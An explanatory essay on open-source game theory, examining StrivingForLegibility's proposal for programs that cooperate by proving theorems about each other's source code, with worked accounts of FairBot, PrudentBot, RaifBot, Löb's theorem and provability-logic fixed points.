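# StrivingForLegibility on cooperation by proof between programs that read each other's source code

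## What does StrivingForLegibility propose, and what is a game between programs that read each other's code?

Open-source game theory studies games in which each player delegates the decision to a computer program that can read the other programs' source code before it acts. ("Open-source" refers to this mutual access, not to software licences.) The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating, yet each gains more by refusing. If people play it once, without a binding contract, the textbook prediction is that both refuse. But mutual cooperation can be stable between programs that can read each other's code. Game theorists have known this since the 1980s, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that such programs can cooperate by proving theorems about each other.

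StrivingForLegibility is the pseudonym of a writer on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the work on proof-based cooperation first appeared. The posts give no real name, profession or institution. The sequence *Delegative Decision Theory* has eighteen short posts and starts from the question "What sorts of software should we delegate our decision-making to?" The first post appeared on 21 December 2023 and the last on 30 January 2024, according to LessWrong's *Open Source Game Theory* page.

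According to the opening post, software that decides for people must choose badly in some situations. Suppose someone offers the software a prize for saying correctly whether a given program will ever stop running. Software that always chose the best option would always win, and so would solve the halting problem, which no computer can solve in general.

StrivingForLegibility sets out the proposal in three later posts. "Social Choice Theory and Logical Handshakes" (29 December 2023) starts from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a piece of software has some property. Engineers normally use it to check that a program meets its specification. StrivingForLegibility wants programs to use it on each other, so that each can do its part of a jointly best plan once it has verified that the others will do theirs. The post calls this arrangement a logical handshake. Part of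 the appeal is safety, because software can carry out a decision rule without wanting anything itself.

"In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy" (18 January 2024) considers which players can take the other's decision into account. In an ordinary simultaneous game, neither player sees the other's choice, and in a sequential game, the second player sees the first's. Programs that can read each other's code can each try to make their output depend on the other's, which StrivingForLegibility calls a strategic time loop. "Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy" (19 January 2024) extends the idea to programs that respond to what their counterparts would do in some other game. The dollar figures below also come from it.

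### The dilemma in dollars

StrivingForLegibility borrows a setup from Nicky Case in which Alice and Bob each stand in front of a machine. If Alice puts $100 into her machine, $200 comes out of Bob's, and vice versa. Putting the money in is cooperating, and keeping it is defecting. Each chooses without seeing what the other does.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | Alice +$100, Bob +$100 | Alice −$100, Bob +$200 |
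| **Alice defects** | Alice +$200, Bob −$100 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets $200 by defecting and $100 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets $0 by defecting and loses $100 by cooperating. Defecting leaves her $100 better off in both cases, because nothing she puts into her own machine comes back to her. Game theorists say defecting *dominates*. Bob is in the same position, so if both players follow this reasoning, they each get nothing instead of $100.

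People do find ways around this. Suppose Alice and Bob then play a second game, in which they divide $1,000. Alice proposes a split, and if Bob rejects it, neither gets anything. She can offer him $500 if he cooperated in the first game and $300 if he defected. Defecting then earns Bob an extra $100 in the first game but costs him $200 in the second.

Without a second game, Alice can still gamble that Bob, who faces the same choice, will reason as she does. StrivingForLegibility puts the break-even probability at one half in a simplified model, since Alice risks $100 to gain $100 when she could be sure of at least $0 by defecting. That is too low because it leaves out the $200 she would win by defecting if Bob cooperated. If Bob's choice matches hers with probability *p*, cooperating earns her 200*p* − 100 dollars on average and defecting earns her 200(1 − *p*), so cooperating pays more only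 when *p* is above three quarters. Access to Bob's source code could replace this guess with something she can check.

### Programs in place of players

*Loebian cooperation, version 2* (2012), a LessWrong post by another pseudonymous author, cousin_it, uses a simple set-up. Alice writes a program A and Bob writes a program B. Each program takes the other's source code as input and returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). The two answers, A(B) and B(A), determine the payoffs as in the table. Neither player can change their program after seeing the other's, so any flexibility they want has to be in the code already.

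Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave this kind of game its standard solution concept. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. This is the familiar Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone, applied to the larger game in which the available moves are programs. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the dilemma itself. It can still be the outcome of a program equilibrium, and Tennenholtz's example needs one line:

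`IF my program = the other program THEN cooperate ELSE defect`

The program compares the two texts character by character. Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a list of instructions and a file that programs can read. If Alice and Bob both submit this line, the texts match and each gets $100. If Bob submits anything else, the texts differ, Alice's program defects, and Bob gets at most $0, so he has no reason to switch. The same is true for Alice.

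This is consistent with the argument that defecting dominates, because that argument compared Alice's two options while holding Bob's action fixed. Here Bob's action depends on Alice's program, so she cannot change her program and assume that his will still cooperate.

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result. In any game, program equilibria can produce every combination of expected payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their actions, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others could hold that player to. In the machine game that amount is $0. Alice and Bob could therefore have an equilibrium in which Alice always pays in and Bob pays in six times out of ten, which gives Alice $20 on average and Bob $140. If either submits a different program, the other's program defects. Two programs that defect against everyone are also in equilibrium. Program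 equilibrium shows that cooperation can be stable once both players have chosen suitable programs, but it doesn't explain how they would come to choose them.

Barasz and colleagues trace the code-matching program to papers by Howard and McAfee that predate Tennenholtz's. They also note that in the 1980s Ken Binmore considered players who exchange their code, but still dismissed cooperation in the dilemma as irrational.

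### Where code matching fails

Suppose Alice writes "if the two programs are identical, cooperate; otherwise defect", and Bob writes "if the two programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Both programs follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so both defect and both players get nothing. Even a renamed variable or a stray space would cause this. Barasz and colleagues call this kind of program CliqueBot, since it cooperates only with a clique of exact copies, and they expect a population of such programs to resemble a war between incompatible cliques. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, likewise describe the equilibria in Tennenholtz's general proof as "very brittle".

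Alice could add a list of other programs she is willing to accept. The list helps only with programs she has thought of in advance, and she has to do all the reasoning about whom to trust before the game starts.

Looser matching can be exploited. In AXRP's *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of an AI safety podcast, the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament in which many entrants searched the opponent's code for a particular string that stood for a promise to cooperate, and cooperated if they found it. An opponent can include the string and defect anyway. Filan concedes that the approach does not quite make sense on reflection, but he still thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation.

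A more natural idea is for each program to run its opponent and see what it does, but two programs that both start this way never return an answer. Alice's program runs Bob's on her code, Bob's starts by running Alice's on his code, Alice's starts by running Bob's again, and so on. Cooper and colleagues study programs that do run their opponents. In the work StrivingForLegibility builds on, programs prove something about their opponents instead of running them.

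### Searching for a proof

That approach began on LessWrong in 2010 with two puzzles in cousin_it's *AI cooperation in practice*. In the easier one, a program A knows its own source code and checks every possible proof up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that A returns 1, and 0 otherwise. The puzzle is to work out which value it returns. In the harder one, two programs, A and B, can each read the other's code. A returns 1 (that is, cooperates) if it finds a proof that A and B return the same value, and 0 otherwise. B does much the same, possibly with a different proof system and length limit.

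cousin_it offered a tentative proof that the single program returns 1 and that the two programs cooperate. The author had been studying the subject for four days and warned readers that the proof was probably wrong or incomplete; several of them went on to check it. Only later did cousin_it come across Tennenholtz's paper, as *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as "program equilibrium"* recounts. The academic work cited there covered code matching, but as far as cousin_it knew it did not include cooperation by proof.

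LaVictoire (2013), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post announcing the paper of the same name, credits cousin_it's 2010 post with the program now known as FairBot. FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The program in cousin_it's post was slightly different because it looked for a proof that both programs do the same thing. Neither rule requires the two programs to have identical text, since a proof can concern what a program does, however it is written.

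### Peano Arithmetic, the box and Löb's theorem

A program that searches for proofs needs definite rules for what counts as a proof. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, a short list of axioms about the whole numbers and the ordinary rules of logic. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and one can encode any string as a number, so statements such as "program A returns 1" or "this string is a valid proof" become statements of arithmetic. PA can therefore express claims about programs and about what PA itself can prove.

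Logicians write □*p* for the statement that PA has a proof of *p*. This is easy to confuse with *p* itself, but □*p* is always about the existence of a proof, even when *p* is about whole numbers or a program's output. Anyone who trusts PA will accept □*p* → *p*, "if *p* is provable, then *p*", for every *p*. But PA itself, if it is consistent, does not prove all of these sentences.

It does not. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb found in the 1950s, can be put in one line:

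**If PA proves □*p* → *p*, then PA proves *p*.**

So PA can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p*" only when it can already prove *p*. Yudkowsky (2020), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, uses "1 + 2 = 5" as *p*. If PA could prove "if 1 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 1 + 2 = 5", it could also prove 1 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove even this harmless-looking conditional.

The argument for the theorem uses a sentence L that PA can prove equivalent to "if L is provable, then *p*", or □L → *p*. (L gets hold of its own text by the same sort of device that allows a program to contain a copy of its own code.) It then goes as follows:

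1. Suppose L is provable. Then PA also proves that L is provable, because PA can always confirm that a given proof is valid. From L and □L together, PA derives *p*. PA can carry out this whole piece of reasoning about itself, so PA proves □L → □*p*.
2. By the theorem's assumption, PA proves □*p* → *p*. Combined with the first step, this means that PA proves □L → *p*.
3. But □L → *p* is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, therefore proves □L, and therefore proves *p*.

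The theorem is useful here because a programmer can write code that makes its assumption hold. In cousin_it's easier puzzle, for example, let *p* be "A returns 1", and suppose for now that there is no limit on proof length. A's code guarantees that if *p* has a proof, the search will find it and A will return 1. PA can prove this from the code, so PA proves □*p* → *p*. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves *p*, so the search finds a proof and A returns 1.

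A only checks whether strings of symbols are valid proofs, and each check finishes. Some readers of the 2010 post expected 0 because they thought A would have to work out what A does before it could answer, and so on without end. That would be right if A ran itself, but it doesn't. The puzzle is a code version of a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence that asserts its own provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that Löb's theorem answered this question by showing that such a sentence is provable, and so true.

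StrivingForLegibility claims that cooperation built on this theorem is robust, in that programs by different authors can reach a jointly good outcome without sharing any text and with no risk that one of them cooperates alone. StrivingForLegibility also claims that it is practical. According to the December 2023 post, programs of this type can in general run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and the post of 18 January 2024 points to existing tools that analyse other software automatically. LaVictoire, who co-authored the result on which both claims rest, was more guarded about its use in 2013, calling it "a far cry from a practical approach".

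## Why do FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate, and is "a stable loop" the right explanation?

Both claims depend on what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates, which seems to allow either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on whether the two can prove each other's cooperation. In a version with a limit on proof length, the program cooperates if the limit is large enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, roughly 95% predicted that the search would reach the limit without finding a proof and the program would defect.

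### FairBot against FairBot

Let F stand for "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot is its own opponent, so F is true exactly when PA can prove it (F ↔ □F). The single program in cousin_it's easier puzzle is in the same position. PA proves □F → F from the code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves F, and FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The argument doesn't assume that FairBot will cooperate, since □F → F only describes what it would do if there were a proof.

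This derivation relies on both players being the same program, which Barasz and colleagues call "a tidy logical accident", so they repeat it for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's" and B be "Bob's FairBot cooperates with Alice's". The definitions give A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. Suppose PA proves "A and B". Then it proves B, which makes Alice's program cooperate, and it proves A, which makes Bob's program cooperate. This reasoning can be carried out within PA, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B). Löb's theorem then gives "A and B", and Alice and Bob get $100 each.

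FairBot defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so unless PA is inconsistent, FairBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. More generally, as long as everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable.

FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that it does. FairBot would cooperate only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, which PA also disproves, so "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to "PA is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This explains an odd feature of PrudentBot's definition.

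### PrudentBot and its second test

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and earns $100 when defecting would have earned it $200. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and defend that view with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could defect by mutating and putting its host in hospital, where it might cause a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Technically, the sick person is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, but few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

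PrudentBot is their remedy. It cooperates with an opponent X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with one more axiom, that PA is consistent. In symbols, with ⊥ for a contradiction and X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", the definition is

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

The test against DefectBot checks whether X's cooperation depends on its opponent. The four standard matches have the following results, with payoffs from the machine game.

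| Opponent X | PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot | PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot | PrudentBot's move | X's move | Payoffs (PrudentBot, X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperate | Cooperate | $100, $100 |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperate | Cooperate | $100, $100 |
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | Defect | Cooperate | $200, −$100 |
| DefectBot | No | Yes | Defect | Defect | $0, $0 |

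CooperateBot fails because it cooperates with DefectBot too. DefectBot fails because PA cannot prove that it cooperates with anyone.

FairBot defects against DefectBot if PA is consistent. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects. PA can prove that this proof exists, and therefore that FairBot passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test. PrudentBot then cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. These are the same equations as for two FairBots, so Löb's theorem again gives cooperation. The same argument works for two PrudentBots, because PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, which leaves P ↔ □P, where P is "PrudentBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

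Suppose PrudentBot used plain PA for both tests. PA cannot prove that this variant defects against DefectBot, because such a proof would again establish PA's consistency. Two copies of the variant would therefore fail each other's test and defect. The variant would also defect against FairBot, for the same reason.

Even with PA+1, PrudentBot defects against some reasonable opponents. A reader commenting on *Is there only one FairBot?*, an August 2026 LessWrong post by transhumanist_atom_understander, describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program cooperates with copies of itself and is unexploitable, but PrudentBot defects against it. To prove that the program defects against DefectBot, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency. A PrudentBot that used PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, would cooperate with it.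 Barasz and colleagues note more generally that using a stronger system for this test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

A program also needs some test of this kind to tell FairBot from CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved this for modal agents, idealised players whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponents' behaviour. If such a player considers only how the opponent acts towards it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Once PA proves that the player cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so the player has no basis for treating FairBot and CooperateBot differently.

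### Strategic time loops

StrivingForLegibility offers a more intuitive account in *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, based on the strategic time loop, in which each decision would depend on the other. Compositional game theory, which builds large games out of smaller ones, represents the flow of information with arrows and does not allow them to form a loop. The post therefore proposes adding a module, the logical crystal ball, that predicts another program's output. Each decision then depends on a prediction of the other decision, and that prediction may be missing.

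StrivingForLegibility treats proof search as a way of looking for stable loops. When FairBot faces itself, mutual cooperation is consistent with each program having proved that the other cooperates, so StrivingForLegibility infers that the search succeeds and both programs cooperate.

ContrarianBot tries to do the opposite of what its opponent does. It defects if it proves that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise it cooperates. Let K be "ContrarianBot cooperates with itself", so that K ↔ ¬□K. If PA proved K, ContrarianBot would find the proof and defect, and PA would have proved something false. So PA cannot prove K, and ContrarianBot cooperates, which makes K true. K is equivalent to its own unprovability, like the sentence Gödel used for his first incompleteness theorem. StrivingForLegibility treats this as an unstable loop, which proof search handles by finding no proof.

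RaifBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Let R be "RaifBot defects against itself". The definition gives R ↔ □R, the same equation as for FairBot, so R follows by Löb's theorem. Two RaifBots therefore defect against each other and get nothing.

Critch and colleagues proved the same result for programs with a sufficiently large limit on proof length. They call the bounded version of RaifBot CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") and the bounded version of FairBot DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). Many of their readers expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily, since it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. Critch and colleagues see a possible parallel in human institutions. Two institutions may cooperate mainly because they know too little about each other to predict defection. If each is ready to defect once it can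 predict the other's defection, becoming transparent could lead them both to defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that such institutions consider switching to a DUPOC-like policy before they become transparent.

### One solution each

RaifBot is a problem for the stable-loop explanation. Two RaifBots also seem to form a consistent loop in which both cooperate because neither finds a proof of defection. If consistency were enough for FairBot's search to succeed, it is hard to see why this loop should fail. StrivingForLegibility answers that "there are generally multiple stable loops", and that RaifBot's search finds a bad one.

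The "stable loop" explanation would be right if each program could respond directly to the other's output. Two copies of "cooperate if and only if the other does" give F ↔ F, which holds whether F is true or false, while two copies of "do the opposite of the other" give K ↔ ¬K, which has no solution. Barasz and colleagues mention an earlier approach by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, which looked for consistent combinations of strategies that depend on each other's outputs. That approach yields several answers or none in many interesting cases.

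FairBot's equation, F ↔ □F, has a unique solution because the F on the right-hand side is inside a box. This follows from a theorem that Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the main modal result about provability logic. If an equation describes a statement *p* in terms of itself, and *p* occurs on the right-hand side only inside boxes, then the equation has a solution that doesn't mention *p*. The solution is unique in the sense that any two solutions are provably equivalent. All the equations above for FairBot, PrudentBot, ContrarianBot and RaifBot meet this condition.

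Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an entry in an online collection of mathematical explanations, shows how to compute the solution. The method works out whether a statement is true at level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on. (The levels come from the possible-worlds semantics of provability logic.) At each level, □*p* is true if *p* is true at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so □*p* is automatically true there. For the three equations this gives:

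| Level | F ↔ □F (FairBot cooperates) | R ↔ □R (RaifBot defects) | K ↔ ¬□K (ContrarianBot cooperates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | True | False |
| 1 | True | True | True |
| 2 and above | True | True | True |

For equations like these, a solution that is true at every level is provable in PA. A solution that is false at first and true from some level on is true, but PA cannot prove it. Each entry depends only on the entries above it, so the table can be filled in only one way. ContrarianBot's equation also has a solution, equivalent to "PA is consistent". The loop looks contradictory only if one confuses "PA proves K" with "K".

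We still need to explain what rules out two FairBots defecting. In *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, another post from August 2026, transhumanist_atom_understander describes mutual defection as a circle of suspicion. Each player defects because the other might, which looks just as self-consistent as mutual cooperation.

The circle fails because the players don't get to choose whether a proof exists. Suppose PA had no proof of F. Then adding "F is false" to PA as an axiom would not create a contradiction. The enlarged system could use F ↔ □F to prove that PA does not prove F, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem says that no consistent system containing PA can prove its own consistency. So PA does prove F, and the players cannot both defect for lack of a proof.

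The same post explains cooperation more intuitively by defining fairness differently. A player *betrays* an opponent if it defects when there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. Suppose Alice's program is fair and there is a proof that Bob's cooperates. Then there is also a proof that Bob's program doesn't betray hers, because betrayal requires defecting. Alice's program therefore cooperates, which means that a fair program never betrays anyone. If Bob's program is also fair and can prove that Alice's is, it can prove that hers won't betray it, so it cooperates. Likewise, Alice's program cooperates if it can prove that Bob's is fair.

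This argument does not use Löb's theorem, although the proof that the two definitions of fairness are equivalent does. The definition goes back to James Payor. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023), Andrew Critch used Payor's lemma to prove cooperation within a group in about six lines of logic. He estimated that the equivalent proof using Löb's theorem takes about eighteen lines, including a proof of the theorem itself.

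*Is there only one FairBot?* uses uniqueness to compare three definitions of FairBot. Here P means "this program cooperates" and Q means "its opponent cooperates". The usual FairBot satisfies P ↔ □Q. The program in cousin_it's 2010 post, which looked for a proof that both players do the same thing, satisfies P ↔ □(P ↔ Q). Payor's version satisfies P ↔ □(□P → Q). Substituting □Q for P in the second or third equation gives a theorem of provability logic, so □Q is a solution to both. Since solutions are unique, all three programs make the same choice against any given opponent.

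FairBot's and RaifBot's equations have the same form and the same solution, "true", so the two programs do not end up in different loops of a single system. The true statement is that the program cooperates in FairBot's case and that it defects in RaifBot's. The explanation in Barasz and colleagues, that "the positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between the two outcomes, fits this better than talk of stable loops. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default, so Löb's theorem works in favour of cooperation. RaifBot needs a proof to defect and cooperates by default, so the theorem works in favour of defection.

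### What the ranked list can do

StrivingForLegibility's crystal ball is a module that takes a program, an input for that program and a list of acceptable outputs, with the most desirable first. It should return a proof that the program gives one of these outputs, as high on the list as possible, or an error message explaining why it found no proof. The design includes the list because StrivingForLegibility believes there are multiple loops, and the list is supposed to determine which one the module finds.

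If the programs are already fixed, there are no alternative predictions for the list to select from. A program that always returns the same output on a given input has only one correct prediction, and PA, if consistent, cannot prove two different ones. But the list is part of the code that the other program reads, so the list's order still matters.

Suppose two identical programs each use the module to predict the other's move, and then make the same move. If "cooperate" is first on the list, a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate. PA can verify this from the code, so it proves □F → F, where F is the statement that both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves F, and the programs cooperate. If "defect" is first, the same argument makes them defect. What the programs do after an error message doesn't affect either result. The advice to rank the outputs is therefore sound,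 though not for the reason the post gives. Reordering the list creates a different program, with a different equation to solve.

Abram Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) describes a related procedure in which a program looks for what it can prove would follow from each available action, then takes the action with the best consequence it finds. A commenter on that post calls it "harmful fatalism" to make □*x* → *x* true when *x* is bad, because one then brings about a bad outcome merely in response to believing in it. RaifBot brings about mutual defection in this way.

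Besides ranking the opponent's possible moves, PrudentBot has to check what the opponent would do against DefectBot. This check requires a second call to the module with a different input and, as the failed variant shows, a stronger proof system.

The two players' lists may also conflict. For example, Alice and Bob may want to eat together, but Alice's program ranks the Thai restaurant first and Bob's ranks the Italian one first. Each program goes wherever it can prove the other is going, checking its own favourite first. At level 0, Alice's program picks Thai and Bob's picks Italian. At level 1, they swap. From level 2 on, neither program can prove where the other is going, so each uses the default its programmer chose. Barasz and colleagues list such games among their open problems. FairBot and PrudentBot have natural counterparts in other games, but these reduce the choice of action to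 a coordination or bargaining problem without showing how to solve it.

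## In what sense is this cooperation robust?

StrivingForLegibility calls cooperation by proof robust, which could mean that the cooperation doesn't depend on how the opponent's programmer wrote the code, that no opponent can exploit the program, or that the players reach a good outcome even when there are several. Barasz and colleagues use "robust" only for the first sense. They call a program that is safe from exploitation "unexploitable", and they leave the choice between several good outcomes as an open problem.

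### Independence from the wording of the code

Barasz and colleagues prove that what two modal agents do to each other depends only on the formulas that define them, and that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA can prove that they always behave alike. Alice can therefore rename her variables or rewrite her program in another language without losing Bob's cooperation, provided PA can prove that the new program always behaves like the old one. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against programs that are logically equivalent to it but have different text.

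Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems. The systems need a common core for which Löb's theorem holds. Each system must prove everything the core proves, and the core must be able to prove that it does. Beyond the core, the two systems may contradict each other. For example, one FairBot could use PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other could use PA plus the axiom that PA is *in*consistent. They would still cooperate, because the argument for cooperation uses only PA.

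FairBot can also cooperate with programs that don't search for proofs. One example is the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. The unconditional cooperation stops two such programs from running each other forever. If one player submits an ε-grounded FairBot and the other submits a proof-based FairBot, they cooperate, and neither player gains by switching programs.

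PrudentBot cooperates with fewer opponents than FairBot does. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* mentions a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1. This version cooperates with the ordinary FairBot, but PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot also requires a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and PA+1 can't prove this about the modified FairBot. This extra requirement makes PrudentBot more sensitive than FairBot to the opponent's choice of proof system.

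Giving PrudentBot a stronger system for this test helps only up to a point. For each number K, Barasz and colleagues define a WaitFairBot that cooperates if and only if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. FairBot defects against every WaitFairBot, because PA cannot prove that PA+K is consistent. Barasz and colleagues sketch a proof that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

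### Safety from exploitation

The guarantee that FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable assumes that their proof system proves only true statements. Suppose Alice's FairBot uses the system with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and Bob submits a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. Since PA is consistent, Bob's program always defects. But Alice's system proves that it cooperates, so her program cooperates. She loses $100 and Bob gains $200. The same FairBot cooperates successfully with one using PA+1, so a program can cooperate with opponents whose code differs from its own and still be exploitable.

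In real software, a bug in the proof checker could have the same effect as a false axiom. The guarantee also assumes that Bob runs the program he shows to Alice. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial feature of their setup.

Being unexploitable is a weak measure of how well a program does, since even DefectBot is unexploitable. No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program.

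Restricting the opponents to modal agents doesn't solve this. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot earns $100 against it and PrudentBot earns nothing. Barasz and colleagues show that whenever two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. They reply that TrollBots are unlikely to arise naturally and that PrudentBot is "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet, but they have no formal version of this claim.

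JustBot's safety depends on which opponents it faces. It cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. Modal agents can't exploit JustBot, because they can't treat it differently from FairBot. But a program that compares source text could exploit it by cooperating with FairBot's exact code and defecting against everything else.

Willis (2026), in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, ran into a related problem while looking for a test that takes less computation than proof or repeated simulation. Willis wanted a program that would cooperate with any "nice" opponent, meaning one that doesn't try to exploit an opponent it believes will cooperate. The first version ran the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperated if the opponent did. An opponent can beat this test by detecting that CooperateBot ignores its input, cooperating with it, and then defecting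 in the real game. Willis concludes that an opponent can detect any test that uses a naive strategy.

PrudentBot's test against DefectBot is a test of this kind, and an opponent can fool it. Suppose Bob's program cooperates with everyone except DefectBot, which it recognises by its text. Bob's program passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so PrudentBot cooperates and earns $100. PrudentBot could have defected and earned $200, since Bob's program would have cooperated anyway. But PrudentBot remains unexploitable, because it also requires a proof that the opponent cooperates with it.

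Willis's second version edits the opponent's code so that every attempt to predict the tester returns "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program can still defect. This can go wrong when the opponent has limited time, as with Willis's BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for one second, copies the result if there is one, and otherwise defects. The edited BudgetBot always cooperates, so the tester cooperates, but in the real game BudgetBot may run out of time and defect. FairBot avoids this mistake by checking what the opponent will actually do, instead of what it would do if it predicted cooperation.

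### RaifBot against FairBot

RaifBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, has no such protection. In *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, StrivingForLegibility suggests that a programmer might choose RaifBot to give the other program the benefit of the doubt. RaifBot does even worse against FairBot than against itself.

Let *f* be "FairBot cooperates with RaifBot" and *r* be "RaifBot cooperates with FairBot". The definitions give *f* ↔ □*r* and *r* ↔ ¬□¬*f*. The level-by-level method gives a unique solution:

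| Level | *f* ↔ □*r* (FairBot cooperates) | *r* ↔ ¬□¬*f* (RaifBot cooperates) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | False |
| 1 | False | True |
| 2 and above | False | True |

FairBot defects and RaifBot cooperates, which costs RaifBot's owner $100 and earns FairBot's owner $200. RaifBot searches for a proof that FairBot defects, and cooperates only if the search fails. PA can't prove that such a search fails, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. FairBot therefore finds no proof that RaifBot cooperates, and defects. For the same reason, RaifBot finds no proof that FairBot defects, so it cooperates.

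Critch and colleagues conjecture that the versions with a limit on proof length, DUPOC and CUPOD, reach the same outcome when the limit is large, but they list this as an open problem. The argument above doesn't carry over directly, because PA can in principle prove, by going through every candidate proof, that a *limited* search fails. Such a proof may be too long for the other program to find, but someone would have to show this.

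Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC and CUPOD aren't exact mirror images, because the proof checker doesn't swap the letters C and D. This undermines the argument that, by symmetry, one must cooperate while the other defects, and that the defector must be DUPOC because it can't be exploited. They also consider CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. CIMCIC is unexploitable and cooperates with both itself and DUPOC, but its result against CUPOD is unknown.

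Critch and colleagues also don't know whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Barasz and colleagues wrote that, with the right parameters, all their theorems hold for bounded programs, but Critch and colleagues are less sure that existing results in logic are enough to establish this for every modal agent. DUPOC keeps FairBot's safety under a proof limit, but it cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify within that limit, so it will defect against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled.

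### The logical handshake

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can agree that mutual cooperation is the outcome to aim for. StrivingForLegibility's logical handshake is meant for any game, and works as follows:

1. Each program contains a ranking of outcomes by how good they are for everyone together. StrivingForLegibility calls this its social choice theory.
2. The programs read each other's code and check whether they share the same ranking.
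3. If they do, each finds the joint plan at the top of the ranking and checks whether the others will play their parts.
4. If the check succeeds, each program plays its own part. Otherwise it does something else, such as playing its part of a Nash equilibrium that ranks highly.

Step 3 looks circular, but Löb's theorem makes both checks succeed, just as it does for two FairBots.

This works only if the programs look for the same plan. StrivingForLegibility adds in a footnote that the best plan must be unique or the programs must share a rule for breaking ties. Step 2 is stricter than necessary in one respect, since two programs with different rankings can still cooperate if both rank the same plan first. But a shared ranking may not be enough without a shared tie-breaking rule, as in the game of Chicken.

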